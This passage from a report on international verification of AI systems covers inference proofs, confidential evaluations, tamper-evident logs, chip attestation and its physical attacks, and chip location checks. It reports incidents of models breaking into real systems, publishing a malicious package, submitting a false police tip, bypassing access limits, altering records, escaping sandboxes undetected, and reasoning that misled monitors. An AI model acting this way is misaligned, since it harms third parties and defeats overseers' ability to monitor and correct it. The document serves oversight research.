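| Activation fingerprints | The weights, prompts and replies | The weights and users' text | Up to 100 times faster than the original inference | None in TOPLOC's tests, but laundering gets through |
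| Re-execution with a fixed seed | The weights, prompts, replies and seed | The weights and users' text | One pass through the model per sampled reply | Leaves room at near-ties |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A commitment, a proof and the text it covers | The text, but not the weights | 70–95 times the GPU time of inference for FlashProve | Forgery is practically impossible if the software is correct, but coverage is limited |

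For an open-weight model, D can download the weights and re-execute a sample of replies on its own chips. This takes little compute, and D doesn't need to trust anyone in C for the calculation itself. For a closed model, D has to rely on statistical tests, a neutral cluster or zero-knowledge proofs. Statistical tests are worth running in any case because they need no cooperation from C, and an unexpected result could justify asking for a more intrusive check. A signed statement from the chip about the software it is running would take much less compute than a proof, but D would have to trust the chip.

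Proofs may become cheap enough for routine use. The *AViD Workshop 2026* account describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. A large provider could already afford to prove a small sample. Longer contexts, secret weights, random sampling and a faithful copy of the served model are each available in some prototype, but no tested system combines all four at Maverick's size.

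### What the identity of a model leaves open

A proof ties a reply to the committed weights, but D still has to know that those weights passed the test in A. Pogorelec notes that outside evaluators have the same problem, because they can't confirm that the model they test is the one in service. The testers could ask for proofs during the weapons test and record the commitment with their results. D would then compare it with the commitment behind the replies from C. A match would show that the two models are the same, but not whether the test was any good.

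Models with identical weights can also give different answers if a provider places a hidden instruction before the user's prompt or uses software to filter the answers. Song's design therefore includes hidden prompts in the commitment. A proof of the weights alone would not show that C's provider had added an instruction to ignore the usual safety rules.

Proofs cover only the replies for which someone demands them. C's provider could serve the declared model to D's residents and an untested one to its own military, and produce no proofs for the military's requests. Song adds that a proof shows the provider has a record of a valid computation, but not which GPU did the work. The provider could even produce the record in another country.

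According to Razzaq, Anthropic proposes using FlashProve to, among other things, help regulators confirm that hardware is running inference, as part of rules to slow AI development. To confirm this, D would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. A model that uses 17 billion parameters per token needs roughly 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, at about two operations per parameter. A billion tokens a day then takes 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second could complete in about a day. Generating text usually uses a chip much less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that efficiency, ten chips would be enough. If the provider in C has 5,000 chips, perfect proofs for every reply to D would leave the work of 4,990 chips unexplained.

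## How can a system's properties and recent actions be established?

Suppose D has proof that the provider in C serves the same weights that experts in A tested. D may still doubt the test, and the weights don't show what the model has done since. D needs tests it trusts to learn about the system's properties, which are what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone make a pathogen and how often it ignores its instructions. D also needs records of the system's actions, because a model may have a dangerous ability it has never used, or may have passed every test and then broken into a hospital's computers.

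### Testing a secret model with secret questions

D wants to run its own weapons test, for which its biologists have written 1,000 questions, some of them classified. If the developer saw the questions, it could train the model to fail exactly those, and if D received the model's weights, it could copy them. The account of the *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a set-up, presented by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, in which developers don't share their models and auditors don't share their tests. Such a confidential evaluation could go as follows.

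1. D and the developer agree on a program that will run the test, and on what may leave at the end, such as a score.
2. The developer sends its weights and D sends its questions, both encrypted, to a protected environment on the provider's chips. Before releasing the keys, each side checks a signed statement from the chips that they are running the agreed program. (How far D can trust such a statement depends on the hardware.)
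3. The program puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
4. The score leaves the environment together with the hashes of the weights and the questions. D can then compare the hash of the weights with the commitment behind the replies from C. The program erases everything else.

A score out of 1,000 can carry at most about 10 bits of information, while a large model's weights come to trillions of bits, so the developer risks little by sharing the score. But D also learns little from it. A low score might mean the model doesn't know the answers, refused to give them, or deliberately did badly. D would have to read some answers to tell these apart, and the developer might not agree to that.

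The test needs little computation. At 2,000 tokens per question, a model that uses 17 billion parameters per token could finish in under half an hour of one chip's time, even at a tenth of the chip's usual efficiency. Memory is a bigger obstacle. According to the workshop account, current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for large-scale use with the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Two terabytes of weights would fill at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and confidential computing would have to protect all the chips and the links between them.

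It is harder to seal off a test of an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself with tools such as a web browser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could attack a simulated network, and deliberately left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. In a confidential evaluation, the weights could also leak through an open connection. D and the developer would have to simulate the internet instead, and the model might recognise the simulation.

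The incident is also an example of a government body testing a foreign company's model and publishing an embarrassing result. AISI reported it in August 2026, and Anthropic published its own analysis of the runs in October.

### What a good result leaves open

Forty-three runs were more than enough to reveal behaviour that occurred in a fifth of them. If the behaviour had occurred in only 1% of runs, there would have been about a 65% chance of not seeing it in 43 runs. Adding runs helps only if the test resembles the situations in which the model misbehaves.

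In four incidents during security exercises, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution.

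When Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring real-world behavior from the 30% figure.

A related problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A dishonest developer could also train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The model would then pass D's confidential evaluation even if the hardware and software worked perfectly.

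Test results can also depend on safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. If D tests the model with the filter on, the result applies only to traffic that goes through the filter. Anthropic's own filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. To rule out a similar gap in C, D would need a record for each request showing that the filter ran.

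### Who holds the records of an action

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide the oversight of AI systems into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation, and investigating incidents. An investigator has to reconstruct what the model read, wrote, and did with its tools. Each tool call is a request from the model to other software, for example to open a web page or submit a form.

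No single party necessarily has all of this. When a developer runs its own service on rented chips, the records are typically divided like this:

| Record | Developer | Compute provider | Outside site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Yes | No, unless the customer shares them | Only the text the site received |
| Tool calls | Yes, if the tools run on its service | No, unless the customer shares them | No |
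| Network requests | Often | Address, time and volume, but not encrypted content | Address, time and content |
| Identity of the agent instance | Account and session | Customer and machine | Usually just an internet address |
| Time | By its own clock | By its own clock | By its own clock |

In the running example, the provider in C itself serves the model, so it holds the records in the first two columns. Suppose that at 23:30 on 3 March, someone uses the website of D's customs office to accuse a real importer of smuggling, and the accusation turns out to be invented. D could trace the accusation in four steps.

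1. The customs office looks up the submission in its web log, which contains the text, the time and the sender's internet address.
2. The address belongs to the provider in C. D asks the provider which of its machines connected to the customs office at that time.
3. The provider looks for the session that was using that machine. The session's record should include a tool call that submitted the same text, and identify the agent instance and the customer's account.
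4. D reads the earlier part of the session to find out whether the customer asked for a false accusation or the model invented one by itself.

D controls only the customs log. If the provider says it has no such session, the log still shows that the submission came from one of the provider's addresses, but an ordinary program on a rented machine could have sent it. If the agent's tools ran on the customer's own computer, the address would lead to the customer, and D might never learn of the provider in C.

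### Protecting the records from later changes

The provider in C might want to rewrite the session record once the customs office complains. It can't do so unnoticed if it has already committed to its log. With a chained commitment, it calculates a new link for each record,

linkₙ = H(linkₙ₋₁, H(recordₙ)),

where H is the hash function. Each link depends on the record and on the link before it. Changing, deleting or inserting one record therefore changes every later link. At midnight the provider sends D the day's last link, which takes up 32 bytes with a common hash function, however many records there are. To open one record later, the provider shows D that record and only the hashes of the others, from which D can recalculate the chain.

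The provider would still have had half an hour to alter the record of 3 March before midnight. D could shorten this to a minute by asking for links more often. Like any commitment, the chain can contain false records or leave some out. D can find an omission only by comparing the log with an independent one, such as the customs office's.

Agents can tamper with records too. Case studies by Anthropic include an agent altering records and an agent mislabelling a transcript. The logging software should therefore run where the agent has no permission to write.

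### The false tip in Philadelphia

The incident in D resembles a real one. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted a made-up eyewitness account through the page's form, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

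Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic notified them on 7 October. They then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Both organisations had therefore held a record of the false tip for more than two months without noticing it, because nobody had looked for this kind of action.

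The case is one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on the tool with which Claude fetches web pages.

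The link-shortening cases matter for log design because a log that lists only the addresses an agent requested would show the shortening service and not the page behind it.

Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House on the cases involving US government agencies and notified each agency. To avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems, it does not name the organisations and leaves out some details, so outsiders cannot check most of the report. The Philadelphia case is stronger evidence because the police confirmed the submission from their own records. If the affected agency had been in D, its government would have depended on a company in A to find the case and report it.

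*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic had already introduced a faster check for some misbehaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors models for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It might not have stopped the false tip, because the task in Philadelphia involved using real websites.

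### How long to keep logs, and who reads them

If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, the record of the false tip would have been gone by 17 August. A 90-day limit would have been long enough for that case but not for one of the four break-ins, which Anthropic discovered at least six months after it happened in January 2026.

Text logs take up little storage. A billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, is roughly 1.5 terabytes a year, far less than the petabytes of checkpoints needed to verify a training run. Privacy is a stronger reason than storage to delete logs, since they contain whatever users typed. The provider could keep the hashes for longer than the text, but it can't answer a challenge with the hashes alone.

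Someone also has to search the logs. When Anthropic first looked for break-ins, it scanned about 141,000 session transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had left out other transcripts in which Claude had internet access, including the record of the January break-in. It discovered these only in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

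Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read them. A verifier with this many logs would also need an AI model to read them, and D would presumably not want to use the developer's model.

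### Asking the system itself

A model usually has no memory of other sessions. If D asks a fresh copy what the model did on 3 March, the copy will have no information about the false accusation unless D shows it the record, and its answer will then be an interpretation of the record, not a memory. If the provider has saved the whole session, D can continue it and ask the questions there.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. Because this text is written at the time of the action, it looks like better evidence than a later explanation. Anthropic relied on it in July 2026 when it first described the break-ins. The models had kept referring to the internet as a simulation, and the company concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed it was one. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such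 strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

The worst case involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Anthropic used several methods to test the model's claim that it had been in a simulation.

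- It reran the model from points in the middle of the session, after editing the evidence in front of it. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- It showed individual results from the session to separate copies of Mythos 5. Without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.
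- It asked the model follow-up questions. The answers were inconsistent, and the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply.

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task. D could repeat these experiments only with access to the weights and the full session, which the developer in A would be reluctant to give to a foreign government.

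The biased reasoning also misled a monitor. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the three break-ins it had studied in depth. They flagged two but not the one by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was at risk. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that monitoring a model's visible reasoning misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. AISI's tests of newer models support this warning. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

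Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model that can do difficult work without writing it down could also plan something without the plan appearing in its reasoning.

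AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

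A model's own account is therefore most useful to D when it is incriminating and agrees with the logs. If the session in C contains the sentence "I will make up an accusation", followed by a tool call that submits one, D has some evidence of how the accusation arose. An innocent explanation, or none, is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

### What an outside reviewer could conclude

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments show how much an outsider can establish when the developer cooperates. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as "low", up from "very low" in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that claim for METR in October, based solely on the company's internal version of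 the report.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

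Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR worked under different conditions in two other reviews that year.

| METR's review | What METR could use | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| METR (2026), March, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Risk very low but not negligible |
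| METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), November | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Risk low, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

The reviews cover different risks, so the table doesn't show what extra access alone would change. But access has been growing. In October Anthropic gave four METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and it can't veto what they publish, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside those three companies and Anthropic.

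More access may not settle the question. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret if training may have taught the model to game them. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop such methods. METR could treat Anthropic's internal report as an honest account and look for weak reasoning in it, but a foreign verifier such as D would first have to establish that the facts in it were true.

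The March review also depended on a record that turned out to be incomplete. METR wrote that it was more confident because Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents, though it suspected that some minor misbehaviours had gone undetected. An early version of the same model had carried out the January break-in that Anthropic later found. The break-in happened during a test and not in public use, so METR's statement was correct, but Anthropic's logs already contained evidence of a serious incident when METR wrote it.

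## Can a foreign verifier rely on evidence from the chips themselves?

Test results, invoices and logs come from people D may distrust. Remote attestation is meant to reduce D's dependence on them. A chip signs a report of the software and settings it is running, and D can check the signature from abroad in a fraction of a second, without seeing the model's weights. But the report is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it, and in the running example that key is inside a machine in the provider's building in C.

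### How a chip signs a report

Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of chip features that keep a program's data encrypted in memory and out of reach of whoever administers the machine. Cloud companies sell it to customers who don't want the provider to read their data. Ansari describes the version on Nvidia's H100, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a similar system for protecting its own models. In general, the process goes like this:

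1. At manufacture, the maker fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it checks the maker's signature on the firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip). A security component also hashes each stage of the start-up, so any change to the software changes the final hash.
3. The program runs in encrypted memory that the machine's administrator can't read.
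4. D sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hash and the settings, such as whether debugging is off. The number prevents the provider from replaying an old report.
5. D checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the hash against that of the software it has approved. If both match, a key server can send the machine the keys that decrypt the weights.

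According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs works only with a main processor that has its own confidential computing, such as those from Intel and AMD. D therefore relies on at least two chipmakers.

A valid report shows that a genuine chip started the approved software, but not whether the software is free of mistakes, who the customer is, where the chip is or how many other chips the provider owns. It can show which model is running only if the approved software checks the weights it loads. Anthropic's design puts this kind of sensitive work in a small "loader", the only program that sees decrypted data, so the rest of the server can change often without another review. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's systems, so D would still rely on the developer. Anthropic says it is also exploring designs in which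 other parties validate the code and run their own key servers.

### Whom each side has to trust

Five parties could make a false report look genuine.

- The chip's designer could hide a weakness in the design.
- The factory could alter the chips or copy their keys.
- Whoever holds the maker's signing keys could certify a fake chip.
- The firmware's author could sign an update that reports false hashes.
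- The provider could open the machine and extract a key.

Suppose the United States wants to check American-designed chips in a rival state. It probably trusts the chips' designer, the key holder and the firmware's author, which are all American companies. The leading chip factories are mostly in Taiwan. The main threat is the compute provider, which has unsupervised physical access to the machines and may have help from a government laboratory.

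The rival state would be in a much worse position checking a US data centre that used the same chips. The designer, key holder, firmware author and provider would all be subject to American law, so a valid report would give the rival little more assurance than the US government's word. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and warn that physical defences could hide such weaknesses even better. Nvidia's system is also hard for outsiders to inspect because most of its components are closed and its documentation is fragmented.

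Attestation is more useful if neither D nor C is the chipmaker's home country. D then only needs to believe that the American companies wouldn't help C cheat, and that belief may be reasonable unless the developer in A is also American. D still has to consider whether the provider might cheat.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the confidential computing in widely used server processors. Intel (2025) describes the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM. The third, TEE.fail, extended this work to the newer type of memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building the equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost at around $170,000. They extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then sign false reports for any computer.

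The attack also affected GPUs. Chuang and colleagues ran AI programs without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. The provider in C could do the same, running an undeclared model while a properly configured machine elsewhere supplied the reports.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no countermeasures. Intel notes that an optional setting on some newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how current processors encrypt memory, so they expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

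Intel also advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how well the machines are physically protected. This advice makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts its guards, but in C the guards work for the party being verified.

The claims published in 2026 are less serious for D. In March, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies said he had extracted an important key from an Intel chip. Intel (2026) replied that he had used old, already mitigated flaws on outdated machines. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a study in which a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from a protected machine without opening it, which Intel says careful programming prevents. Such a leak would matter more to the developer in A, whose secrets are in the machine, than to D, because it doesn't let the provider forge a report.

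If D accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, a cheating provider could use TEE.fail to steal one signing key and forge reports for the whole data centre. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically probe or edit thousands of chips one by one, but this attack would not require that. D can make it harder by listing every processor in the building and demanding a report from each. At eight GPUs to a server, the 5,000 chips in C are in 625 servers, and the provider would need a key from every server it wanted to misuse. Even that may not be much of an obstacle, because Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. At that rate, 625 servers would take about 31 hours, plus the time to open and prepare each machine.

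Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from processors known to be in physically secure places. For D, this would mean sealed enclosures or guards that C's government doesn't control. The *AViD Workshop 2026* account also calls for enclosures that prevent tampering, or at least detect and record it.

### Models that fill many chips

When a model is too large for one GPU, the links between GPUs need protection too. According to *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one of the company's modes for using several GPUs together leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. A reply in the thread confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but says the equipment to read it may be hard to obtain because the links are proprietary. A government could probably still obtain that equipment.

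Newer hardware should help. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, extends confidential computing to the whole rack at nearly full speed. Even with 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU, as on an H100, the rack would have 5.8 terabytes, enough for a very large model.

A training run is much larger than one rack. The 10,000 chips in B would fill 139 of these racks, and D would need to know that all of them were working on the same declared run. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists an Nvidia talk about the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system. Chips already in service don't gain these features. Baker and colleagues warn that a scheme based on chips' built-in security might have to replace insecure chips.

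### Checking where a chip is

A chip's key can also help establish where the chip is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

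If the reply takes 6 milliseconds over fibre, the chip is at most 600 km from the landmark. A cautious verifier would instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light in fibre | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
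| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose exporters may not send chips to a country whose border is 1,500 km from the landmark. A 6-millisecond reply rules that country out on either assumption, but a 20-millisecond reply doesn't, because the chip could be over the border or close to the landmark on a slow network. Real cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign, so even chips in permitted places always look farther away than they are. If the data centre were 50 km from the border, a reply could rule the country out only if the landmark were very close to the data centre and the network were very fast.

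Delays can't make a chip look nearer to the landmark, so this method is harder to fool than satellite positioning. But the timing only limits how far away the device holding the key can be. A smuggler who had extracted the key could leave a cheap computer near the landmark to answer while the chip worked in another country. The location check therefore depends on the same physical security as attestation.

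Ansari rates software-based location checks as achievable in the near term. He cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the tracking rules in a proposed US law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia, a member of the association, did not confirm this.

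The proposed law is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to curb smuggling to China. It might not lead to signal timing, since the Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations (statements by companies, not chips) and location trackers as possible ways to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require some security mechanism on exported chips, twice as long as the original bill allowed. Exporters would also have to report evidence of tampering. Rehman objects that the bill describes audits as "periodic" rather than random, which could give the inspected company time to remove incriminating items before the auditors arrive.

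On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on the bill that week. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says the bill draws on the Chip Security Act.

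Location checks would mainly help D count chips. They could show that the 5,000 chips in C's declarations are in C, and reveal any that have gone missing. They wouldn't show what the chips are doing or who is using them from abroad.

### A second processor to watch the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal for hardware designed to settle disputes between governments, which commercial chips were not designed to do. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor", which would monitor the chip's instructions and all the data going in and out. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data and sign claims about both. If anyone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

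Aarne and Petrie discuss three ways to make such a device acceptable to rival states.

- The states could adopt an existing design after a joint review. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan are candidates, because anyone can read their plans.
- They could design a new one together and require a justification for every choice, so that it would be harder to slip in a back door.
- Each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, with all data passing through both. If the outputs differed, the device would lock. Each bloc could also add its own enclosure, one inside the other.

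The third approach requires the least trust but doubles some of the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that raising the security overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost would not rule it out. The blocs would still need to trust whatever compares the two outputs.

Even if a chip's design is trusted, someone could tamper with the chips during manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie propose inspectors in the factories, random allocation of devices to customers, and detailed tests on about one device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 10,000 devices it is over 99.99%, but for a single device it is only 0.1%. Sampling therefore protects well against secret training on thousands of compromised chips but does little against theft, since one compromised device may be enough to copy a model out of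 the system.

No one has built a flexHEG. Its proponents are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years.

### How ready is the hardware?

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, including the provider records and proofs of training already discussed. It sorts them into four levels of readiness.

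| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software, attestation based on commercial products |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Attestation that resists a state, counting operations on the chip, flexHEGs, off-switches |
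| Speculative | No clear route to a working system | Training runs that start only with several governments' keys |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have them. If work had begun when he published in April 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case today's few manufacturers could no longer impose a standard on everyone.

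Ansari based these ratings on published literature, not experiments, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. He also argues that governments shouldn't wait for hardware that nobody can break into. It would be enough if an attack left traces that inspectors could find later, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This standard is easier to meet, but D would need inspectors in C as well as signatures from C's chips.

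### The fear of a remote off-switch

Hardware that can verify a rule can often enforce it too. In one design that Ansari describes, a GPU needs a licence that an authority renews periodically. If the licence runs out, the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, which would leave C's 5,000 chips doing the work of 50. Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each block shuts down its part of the chip unless it receives a fresh licence. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100, but Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for defences against tampering.

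C's government might reasonably refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could turn off during a dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works with the consent of its member states and can't shut down a reactor remotely. Even plain attestation gives some control to whoever runs the key server, because they can refuse to release the keys to a model.

The main proposed safeguard is to divide authority over enforcement. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and Ansari describes proposals that require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. The effect depends on what they have to approve. If all must agree to renew a licence, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by withholding its signature. Requiring all of them to agree before chips are switched off lets any government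 in the group veto action against itself. A majority rule avoids both problems but lets a large bloc act against a small one. Aarne and Petrie also consider a baseline set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a "bill of rights" for chip owners. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out what should happen when a government doesn't respond.

A simpler safeguard is to leave out the licence and build hardware that only reports. D would then learn of a violation but would have to respond diplomatically or economically. C would still need assurance that no later firmware update could add an off-switch, so it would want to review each update before installing it. These reviews would delay urgent security fixes, and D would have to decide how long to keep accepting reports from chips with a known flaw.

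## How can a data centre be checked when neither side trusts the other's equipment?

If D can't rely on the chips in C to report on themselves, it can monitor the data centre's cables instead. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, so taps on every outside cable would give D a record of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. But neither side can safely rely on a tap built by the other, because one made in C could send D false fingerprints, and one made in D could copy the developer's weights and the users' conversations and send them to D.

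Cankaya and colleagues, who proposed hashing all of a data centre's outside traffic, have designed a gateway that avoids this problem. Each side can watch what the other's parts do, so the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

Cheating would still be physically possible with the gateway. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper that Cankaya wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the gateway doesn't have to rule it out, because a government that has signed an agreement will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the harm to the government from being caught exceeds the gain. If that harm is ten times the gain, a detection chance of just over 10% is enough in theory.

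### A gateway on every outside cable

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway. In a typical data centre, the gateway would sit just inside the point where the provider removes the encryption used on the internet.
2. The two sides generate random numbers together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal them, and the gateway combines them bit by bit. Where the bits differ the result is 1, and where they match it is 0, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can steer the result.
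3. A component called an active warden uses these numbers to overwrite the parts of each packet's header that the sender is free to choose. Otherwise, a customer opening 1,000 connections a second could use port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1, and send about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day.
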